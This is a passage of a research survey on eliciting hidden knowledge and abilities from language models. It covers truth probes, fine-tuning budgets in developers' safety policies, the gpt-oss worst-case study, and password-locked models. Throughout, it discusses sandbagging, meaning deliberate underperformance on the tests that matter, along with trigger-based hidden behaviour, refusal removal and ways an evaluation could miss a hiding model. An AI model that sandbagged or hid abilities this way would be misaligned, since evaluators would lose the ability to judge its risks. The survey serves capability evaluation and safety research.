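To tell the two kinds of reporter apart, an experimenter needs cases where the observable answer is wrong and the right one is known. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

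They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. Reporting the right answer and reporting the answer the model is about to output fit the training data equally well, but these two rules disagree on Bob prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, so it mostly reported the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

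In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true example above a random false one. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between those two scores.

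Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Linear probes have the same number of weights on every layer of a model, and both kinds fitted the Alice data, so neither size nor training accuracy would have distinguished them. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer on which a probe came close to its best score on familiar data. This rule resembles the penalty on late-computed variables, and it worked fairly well here.

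Training probes without labels did not by itself avoid the problem. One method looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on easy Alice questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This may be because the model's intended output also reverses when the statement is negated, so it meets the method's requirement just as well as the truth does.

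These results are good evidence that an honest reporter can have a low cost for models of this kind, but they don't contradict the argument about very large predictors. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and had learned from human text. The questions were about topics such as arithmetic and geography, and the models may already represent the answers in roughly human terms. If so, they are well below the crossing point.

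### Whether reporters copy their labellers' errors

The training labels in the Alice experiments were correct, but *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* examines the effect of biased feedback. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on political articles written from progressive or conservative viewpoints. Another AI model judged 82.0% of the original model's responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model had picked up the slant of its training data, although the original model also refused to answer more often.

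The paper proposes labeling each training example with a description of the evaluator, then asking for an ideal evaluator at test time. When the labels stated each article's viewpoint and the test prompt asked for an "UNBIASED" one, 64.8% of the responses were even-handed. With shuffled labels, the figure was 49.4%, so the extra text alone did not help. The correct labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in the biased training.

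In the paper's second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and it could earn a reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. Its rate of false agreement was 47.4% before ordinary training and 47.9% after, so the training had not taught it to agree. The reward for accepting a wrong answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the reward for rejecting one was always 1. If the values were evenly spread, the two rewards were equal on average, and a model that couldn't see the reward for accepting a particular answer had no reason to change.

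Labels stating how easily the evaluator could be misled reduced false agreement to an average of 21.6% when the test prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be misled at all. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. No training example had described an evaluator that hard to mislead, so the models in the successful runs did generalize to a better evaluator than any described in training.

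The Alignment Research Center had considered this kind of extrapolation among the prize proposals. It objected that a reporter trained on judges of increasing care may learn to imitate a more careful judge who can still be fooled, instead of reporting the truth. One-digit addition can't test for this problem, because an ideal judge of a sum knows the answer. In the SmartVault, even a very careful judge might miss the theft.

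Models do not always copy their teachers' errors. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels and often becomes more accurate than its teacher. It still usually does worse than it would with correct labels, as *Trust Functions* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. Which errors carry over depends on both models. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that a simplified student model inherits only part of its teachers' error, so the most accurate teacher is not necessarily the best one. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that theoretical work on the effect has generally assumed clean data, while real labels often contain systematic biases. A human simulator would reproduce the errors those biases cause.

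Human labels can hold back a model that is better than the labellers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people labelled examples for a task at which pre-trained models far outperform people. Their labels for the 48 examples used in a prompt were only 53.8% accurate, and the model performed below its ability with that prompt. Labels so close to chance might only have failed to make the task clear, so the result doesn't show that the model copied particular mistakes.

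Correct labels on easy questions do not guarantee an honest reporter either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They tested it, along with several methods that use no labels, on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

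Canavan and colleagues also used political statements that had separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except one type of ensemble gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. They suggest that the methods find whichever property stands out most in the model's activations. A probe that follows a character's opinion does roughly what a human simulator does, and it can learn to do so without any wrong labels. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, which might do better.

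None of these studies trains a reporter on easy questions that people labelled, including the mistakes they naturally make, and then tests it on hard questions that those people reliably get wrong. Even when the labels are correct, researchers disagree about how well training on easy questions prepares a model for hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study in which training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones, and others in which training on hard questions worked better.

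Some recent work on truth probes suggests that models represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one linear probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from ones they did not. The two directions in the activations were nearly at right angles, so the probes detected different things, though the truth probe might be tracking how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. Since both probes are linear, reading off what people believed may be no harder than reading off the truth once someone has labelled examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) cautions that truth probes probably detect statements that are both true and widely accepted, so it is unclear how they would classify a fact that a model had discovered and people had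 not.

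## Fine-tuning budgets in safety evaluations

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can build a reporter they would trust to describe what it knows. They test it for dangerous abilities instead, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight language model that anyone can download and modify. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model beat the experts after OpenAI's researchers trained it further.

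The zero was accurate for someone who asked plainly, but not for someone who had downloaded the weights. Users of a hosted model can reword their prompts or connect the model to other software. Someone who steals the weights can do anything to the model that their money and skill allow. Evaluators use elicitation to estimate what each of these people could get from the model.

Testers can easily do too little to elicit a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) admits in a history of its safety policy that some evaluations in the policy's first year left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

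With enough training, a model can learn almost anything, so evaluators have to limit how much they fine-tune it. That limit works as a definition of capability, because evaluators say a model "can" do whatever they get it to do within the budget.

### Anthropic's 1% rule

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set this limit at "less than 1% of the total training cost". It sorted models into safety levels and promised to pause training or delay release if it lacked the protections a level required. A model reached the third level if, immediately or after further work within that limit, it could substantially increase the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with the risk from search engines and textbooks. A model also reached that level if, under the same conditions, it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human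 help, by succeeding at half of a list of test tasks.

In the general form, the class of procedures consisted of the best techniques Anthropic knew of, including fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The unit was cost, with a threshold of 1% of the cost of training. The comparison with search engines and textbooks was a partial control because it discounted help that people could get without the model.

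The rule assumed that someone might steal the weights. Anthropic pointed out that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's refusal training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model, so refusing did not keep a model below the third level. It wanted the level to reflect the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities". A model that would be dangerous if stolen could still be acceptable as a service, because refusals did count in a separate test for third-level models that Anthropic wanted to release. That test measured effort in labour. To pass, a model had to give no seriously dangerous help to leading experts who spent at least many dozens of hours on each topic.

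As an account of knowledge, the 1% rule has the same weakness as the Codex definition, because a model could reach the third level with an ability it learned entirely during the test. For a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, 1% would cover about 150 billion more tokens at the same cost per token, which is more than it took to teach Codex to program.

The rule is also an awkward estimate of what a thief could do, because the thief's budget doesn't depend on what the developer spent. The limit is $100,000 for a model that cost $10 million to train, which a well-funded group could easily exceed, but $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion, which far fewer groups could match.

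Anthropic expected elicitation techniques to improve after a test, so it planned to repeat its tests every three months. It also planned to repeat them whenever a model's effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as more computation, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore quadruple its effective compute before the next and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

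### Rules that name an attacker instead of an amount

Anthropic dropped both the 1% figure and the sixfold margin in October 2024. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had found that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science was not mature enough to say how large the margin should be. Evaluators now had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries.

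Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, applied this idea in more detail. Researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model, using enough resources to draw conclusions about realistic attackers. They tested models without safety training and had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to account for techniques available to a moderately resourced group, but not those that required confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure.

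The 2025 policy required Anthropic to consider a full new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect, so a month in which someone published a much better training method counted the same as a month without progress.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets no fine-tuning budget. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, setting out its evidence about what its models can do and its reasoning about the danger. The policy still specifies the type of actor when it describes dangerous abilities. For known chemical and biological weapons, the actors are people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons of these kinds,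 the actor is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also describes an adversary without specifying a budget. Evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract. Testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolding available. If the adversary will have more access, testers go further, for example by fine-tuning the model when OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because elicitation methods keep improving.

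In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising this framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity. Here too, OpenAI considered more than the model's answers to plain questions, since the judgement concerned what Astra could do with the right tools and access.

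| Policy | Procedures | Unit | Budget | Assumed actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | best known techniques, including fine-tuning and scaffolding | cost | less than 1% of training cost | someone who steals the weights |
| Anthropic, 2025 | scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, without safety training | none | enough to represent realistic attackers | a moderately resourced group |
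| Anthropic, 2026 | not specified | none | none | from people with a basic technical background to a team with millions of dollars |
| OpenAI, 2025 | best settings and scaffolding, with few refusals; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | none | enough to match the adversary | the adversary in each threat model |

A rule based on what a realistic attacker would try avoids tying the attacker's budget to the developer's, but it is harder to check than a fixed percentage. An auditor with access to the accounts could verify that a company had spent 1% of the training cost on elicitation, but two careful teams could disagree about what such an attacker would try. A company's statement that a model cannot do something has no exact meaning until the company also describes what it tried.

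### A worst-case test of an open-weight model

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect relevant data, and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. A seven-figure budget is 1% of the cost of a training run between $100 million and $1 billion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company went beyond prompting because anyone with the weights might add harmful abilities, so a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways to modify the model.

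The researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with the in-house reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They also trained separate versions to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, one on biology questions with a web browser and the other on 264 cybersecurity competition puzzles with a computer terminal.

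The comparison models were other open-weight models and OpenAI o3, a closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level of ability at which the company requires strong safeguards before release. If the fine-tuned model did no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On a set of tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for this task.

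Fine-tuning had less effect in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, and the company released it.

The difference between the two fields partly reflects how much hidden knowledge there was to reveal. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and adding a browser. Ending refusals revealed knowledge the model already had, but the browser supplied information from the web as the model answered, so that part of the gain didn't have to come from the weights. In cybersecurity, the model had never refused the tasks, and it didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. It failed mostly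 for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and it had already been trained extensively on long tasks.

More attempts would also have raised the scores. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. They point out that an attacker working privately might be able to make that many attempts, but one who needs to avoid notice on a live system probably could not. Measuring elicitation cost in dollars or bits would leave out this risk of discovery.

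The study's upper limit on what the imagined adversary could do is only as reliable as its choice of training procedures. It relied mainly on reinforcement learning, but an adversary might instead continue pre-training on relevant text, a more direct way to add facts. OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of the model's pre-training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting it back might produce further gains, but they did not test this.

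They do have some evidence that such gains would not come quickly. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for its o4-mini model, and the two still did about equally well in biology once neither refused. However, halving some of the data is much milder than removing it, and O'Brien and colleagues' models lacked the filtered knowledge when tested.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the danger that gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues compared a heavily elicited gpt-oss with models that had undergone much less elicitation and no fine-tuning to bring out harmful abilities. Even without it, one of those models scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss on most of the biology benchmarks.

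### When elicitation bounds risk

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, but deciding whether to release a model requires an upper bound. Redwood Research examines what has to be true for elicitation to provide one. Evaluators start with a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then construct a similar test task, get the best performance they can, and use it to estimate the worst that could happen in real use. They have to allow for people who might misuse the model and for the possibility that the model behaves differently once deployed.

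To account for attackers' labor and skill, evaluators use a red team, a group that plays the attacker. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labor and skill than all likely lone terrorists combined, so the terrorists are unlikely to get more from the same model. But no red team can represent everyone who does machine-learning research, and researchers' methods keep improving. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat its tests as methods improve and respond if the results get worse. After releasing the weights, it can still repeat the tests, but it can't withdraw the model. The gpt-oss study therefore had to use 2025 methods to set an upper bound on what future attackers could achieve.

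Accounting for the model's behavior is harder, because it might be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). It might also be averse to harmful tasks, or imitate a human approach to a task when another would work better. Redwood Research describes two elicitation methods and the argument needed to support each.

**Prompting a helpful-only model.** Developers train a version of the model to comply with every request, then ask it to do its best on the test. For this to reveal the model's full ability, three claims have to hold:

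1. The developers have listed all the plausible reasons for poor performance.
2. Most of these would also have shown up during helpful-only training, which would have removed them.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

General reluctance to cause harm probably satisfies the second claim if the training includes some dangerous tasks. Sandbagging might not, because a model could sandbag only on the few tests that matter most. Developers then need evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, for example that it can't produce the strategy when prompted, or that its scores follow the trend of earlier models. Redwood Research thought the models of the time weren't capable of targeted sandbagging, but this evidence weakens as models get better at strategic reasoning.

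**Fine-tuning on the dangerous ability.** Developers train the model on some examples of the task and test it on others. The argument again has three parts:

1. If the model would sandbag on the test examples, it would also do so on the training examples.
2. Sandbagging makes its training score worse.
3. Training removes behaviour that makes the score worse.

The third part is plausible because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", and a model may need very few examples to learn it. The first part can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose developers have ten dangerous tasks, train on five and test on the rest. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with another AI system, and collusion appears only in the test tasks, the model never sandbags during training, so training does not correct it.

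The second part can fail if people provide the examples. Imitating a person may work less well than a strategy the model could find itself, and human judges may not recognise a good answer. A model might also distinguish the demonstrations from its own outputs, imitate them faithfully during training, and still underperform when it generates its own answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the model on its own attempts, but the model could then not try its best strategies, so training would never reward them. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model follows them.

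Fine-tuning can also succeed by teaching a model an ability it didn't already have. Redwood Research gives the example of behaving well in tests but harmfully when a prompt mentions the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a small early language model, could probably learn this if developers trained it on the task directly, so success would be weak evidence of what the model could do before. Training on less similar tasks reduces this risk, but it also makes it easier for a sandbagging model to perform well in training and badly in the test. Redwood Research recommends checking elicitation procedures on models that researchers have trained to hide an ability, such as password-locked models.

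### Whether it matters that an ability was taught

For misuse, it seems not to matter whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches a new one. If an attacker can make a model dangerous for a million dollars, the model is equally dangerous either way. Anthropic's 1% rule and the gpt-oss study counted both kinds of ability. An evaluator who excluded the taught abilities would underestimate what people could do with the weights.

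The cost still depends on whether a model already has an ability or must be taught it. Suppose removing one model's refusals costs $500, while teaching another model a missing skill costs $900,000. A pass-or-fail evaluation with a $1 million budget would count both models as capable. It would not show that many more people can afford the first change, or that real attackers with only half that budget could not afford the second.

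Teaching also requires someone with the right material. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have, and they give this as a reason to treat their result as an upper limit on how much the model could help novices. A novice working alone would probably achieve less, but an expert could fine-tune the model once and publish the new weights. People have already published non-refusing versions of several open-weight models. The effort that matters for a novice may then be the effort of finding and downloading someone else's work.

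The distinction matters when evaluators ask how much a particular release adds to the danger. Withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker's data would teach the same ability to similar models that are already public. To test this, evaluators would have to fine-tune those models in the same way, which the gpt-oss study did not do.

The distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching it also matters when evaluators are worried that a model will act harmfully without anyone modifying it. If evaluators teach an ability to a test copy, the deployed model still lacks it. Assuming that the deployed model has the ability is the safer mistake when choosing safeguards, though it may lead to expensive precautions against something the model can't do. The same assumption is a worse mistake when investigating sandbagging. A model whose score rises after fine-tuning may have been deliberately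 underperforming, or it may have just learned the task, and only the first would be evidence of deception.

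## Experiments on hidden and unused abilities

When researchers hide an ability in a model themselves, they know the ability is there and how well the model performs when using it. They can therefore measure how much of the ability an elicitation procedure recovers. They can also tell when a procedure has missed something, which an evaluator of an ordinary model can't do.

### Password-locked models

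Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made language models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They built each model in three steps:

1. They trained a strong model to do the task well and a much weaker one to attempt it. For programming, these were a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and Pythia-1B.
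2. They put every training problem into a new dataset twice. One copy had the password and the strong model's answer. The other had a wrong password or none, and the weak model's answer.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the strong model on this dataset.

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which gives no hint about how to solve any problem. The model's score with the password therefore shows what it can do, and the researchers tried to reach that score by fine-tuning the model without the password.

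On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a letter from A to D carries at most 2 bits of information and is easy to memorise.

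As a control, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on the weak model's answers, which the models were already imitating. This slightly raised the score on two of the four main tasks, so further training seems to weaken the lock a little regardless of the training data. Good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

When the researchers locked programming and mathematics with different passwords, demonstrations in one subject also recovered the ability in the other. Models with several passwords were less firmly locked to begin with, which makes this result less surprising.

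The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. After training on answers from Llama 7B, which is mediocre at these tasks, the locked models did better than Llama but often much worse than they could with the password, and more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this kind of training may also fall short when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people or models demonstrating the task. They point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for some dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, which might have understated what Claude 3 could do.

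Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise good answers, but no demonstrations. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining why a program was wrong. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model, imitating Pythia-1B, almost never produced a right answer to reward. The procedure also used 32,000 answers, when a handful of good demonstrations would have been enough.

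### Harder locks and deliberate underperformance

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used a lock based on circuit-breaking, a safety technique that trains a model to disrupt its own activations in chosen circumstances. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both ordinary password-locked models and those with the new lock. Activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, failed on both. In programming, only fine-tuning recovered what the new lock had hidden, so an evaluator who tried only prompting would have missed the ability.

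Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, propose that steering fails because a lock made by fine-tuning behaves like a switch, so pushing the activations part of the way has no effect. Setting the relevant part of the activations to its value in an honest model recovered about as much as fine-tuning did.

Recovering an ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team tried to identify those two. It classified one model correctly without training any of them, and two when it could train them. One correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes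 improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't show that a model had been underperforming.

Demonstrations from other tests, on which the models had performed normally, did not restore any of the hidden ability. This fits Redwood Research's argument that training can't correct underperformance that never occurs during training. The password experiments had a different result because the model was underperforming in both subjects.

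### How far planted abilities resemble natural ones

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as a French dictionary for a translation task, does not count. A password-locked model always meets this definition, because its makers trained it to use the hidden ability when given one short sentence. An ordinary model may have an unused ability that no such prompt brings out.

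Planted abilities are probably easier to recover for other reasons too. The researchers had just trained the model to do the task well, so good performance may be unusually easy to elicit. The lock also depends on a simple condition, and the researchers added it last, by fine-tuning. To test whether adding the lock last matters, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply chains of simple functions to four numbers. Some learned with the password from the start, and others got the lock afterwards. The models locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many.

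Taylor and colleagues likewise caution that their models may be easier to restore than ones that underperform because of their own goals. But a model with such goals might be easier to catch if it reasoned about its strategy in writing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard ways to make a model hide an ability: instructing it to underperform and fine-tuning it with a password. Le and colleagues found that these two methods and reinforcement learning each left a different trace in the activations. A detector built on models made with one method may therefore miss those made with another, and natural cases could differ from all of them.

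These experiments are most informative when an elicitation procedure fails. If a procedure can't recover an ability that the experimenter knows is there, its failure to find an ability in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Recovering a planted ability gives only limited assurance that the procedure would work on an ordinary model.

### Counting samples with pass@k

The largest dispute about unused abilities in ordinary models is over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train models to reason. In this method, an automatic checker marks the model's attempts at math or programming problems. The training often raises scores a great deal. Some researchers think it mostly brings out reasoning that the base model (the model before this training) could already produce, while others think it can teach new reasoning.

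Both sides rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 693 samples, since $0.999^{693}\approx 0.5$. Picking out one sample in 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits.

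Lucky guesses count here too. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would do equally well.

Averaged over many problems, pass@k can rank two models differently at different values of $k$. Suppose a base model solves each of 90 problems out of 100 in one attempt out of ten, and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 9%, and its pass@64 is nearly 90%. If after training it solves each of 60 problems in nine attempts out of ten and never solves the other 40, its pass@1 rises to 54% but its pass@64 falls to 60%.

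### Base models that overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were ahead at $k=1$, but the base models passed them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

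Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's right answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it could solve. The base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Making the trained model's samples more varied narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

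The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. A distilled model beat its base model at every $k$ they tested, as one would expect if the stronger model had taught it something new.

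There is less evidence for a general limit than for the crossover. The evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning comes from 16 responses to each of only two problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a more recent crossover in Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those values match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall could be due to a single problem.

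The crossover doesn't always appear. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching through documents in many steps. The trained model's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's in sixteen. But the base model might have caught up with more attempts, since a model that succeeds once in 100 tries fails all sixteen about 85% of the time.

### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

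If training reveals an ability the model already has, the training might work even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by deciding at random, as if by coin toss, whether to reward each attempt. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

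Part of the gain came from a change of style. Before training, Qwen wrote its reasoning as computer code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right and 28.0% of the others. Training with uninformative rewards raised that share to about 90%. If accuracy in each style had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to about 58%, which accounts for roughly 8 of the 21 points.

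Researchers disagree about the rest. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model's probabilities, which can amplify habits that are already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the gains to the model's strength, because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model is mostly right.

Qwen may also have memorised the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards gave steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, the random rewards revealed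 memorised answers rather than an ability to reason.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards as a control for what training teaches. They prove that rewards decided by chance alone carry no information about correctness. They define a model's reachability as the best expected score that an allowed set of training procedures can achieve within a fixed budget. This definition reverses the general form by fixing the cost and measuring how well the model can do.

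They applied the test to OLMo-2, whose developers published copies from many stages of its training, using newly generated arithmetic problems:

- Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards raised the score by more than about half a point on average.
- Near the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points from 2.5%, and random rewards by only 4.3.
- Shortly after the developers switched to more selected data, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points from 13.5%.

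The last gain can't have come from memorised test answers, because the problems were new. But it is an average over eight runs, and four of them produced nearly all of it. At later stages, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to smaller gains. Choosing the best of 32 runs to report also uses the right answers, which adds at most 5 bits of information.

A large gain from random rewards is good evidence that the model already had most of what it needed. But a small gain from them doesn't show that correct rewards taught the ability. For example, OLMo-2 may have been able to solve the problems near the end of pre-training but needed correct rewards to pick out its rare successes.

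### Training thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* used reinforcement learning on school mathematics to train 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model then solved about 91% of the test problems. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with an update of the same size.

Nearly all the ability must have been in the frozen weights, as in Donoway and colleagues' experiments with 100 trained weights, but it is less clear how much the update brought out. The untrained model's score is 76% in the paper's text but 88.2% in one of its tables, and the higher figure would make the gain less than 4 points. Over six sets of problems, most of them harder, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight.

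A model can also score low before the extra training because its prompt is poor. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples. If such a prompt could match the gain from training, the ability is easy to elicit, however much compute the training used.

### Abilities the base model did not show

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't start without a success, because the usual method compares attempts at the same problem and has nothing to reinforce if they all fail. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, explain that the training works only if the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. A run that makes 768 attempts per step will find a success in about half its steps if the success rate is 1 in 1,000, but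 only about once in 1,300 steps if the rate is one in a million.

The strongest evidence of a new ability comes from a case where the base model was never observed to succeed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the machines and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, the small model Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at every test problem.

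The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for complete solutions. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Once the model occasionally produced a complete solution, they switched back to rewarding only complete ones. For about 450 steps, it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and by the end it could solve all 100 test puzzles.

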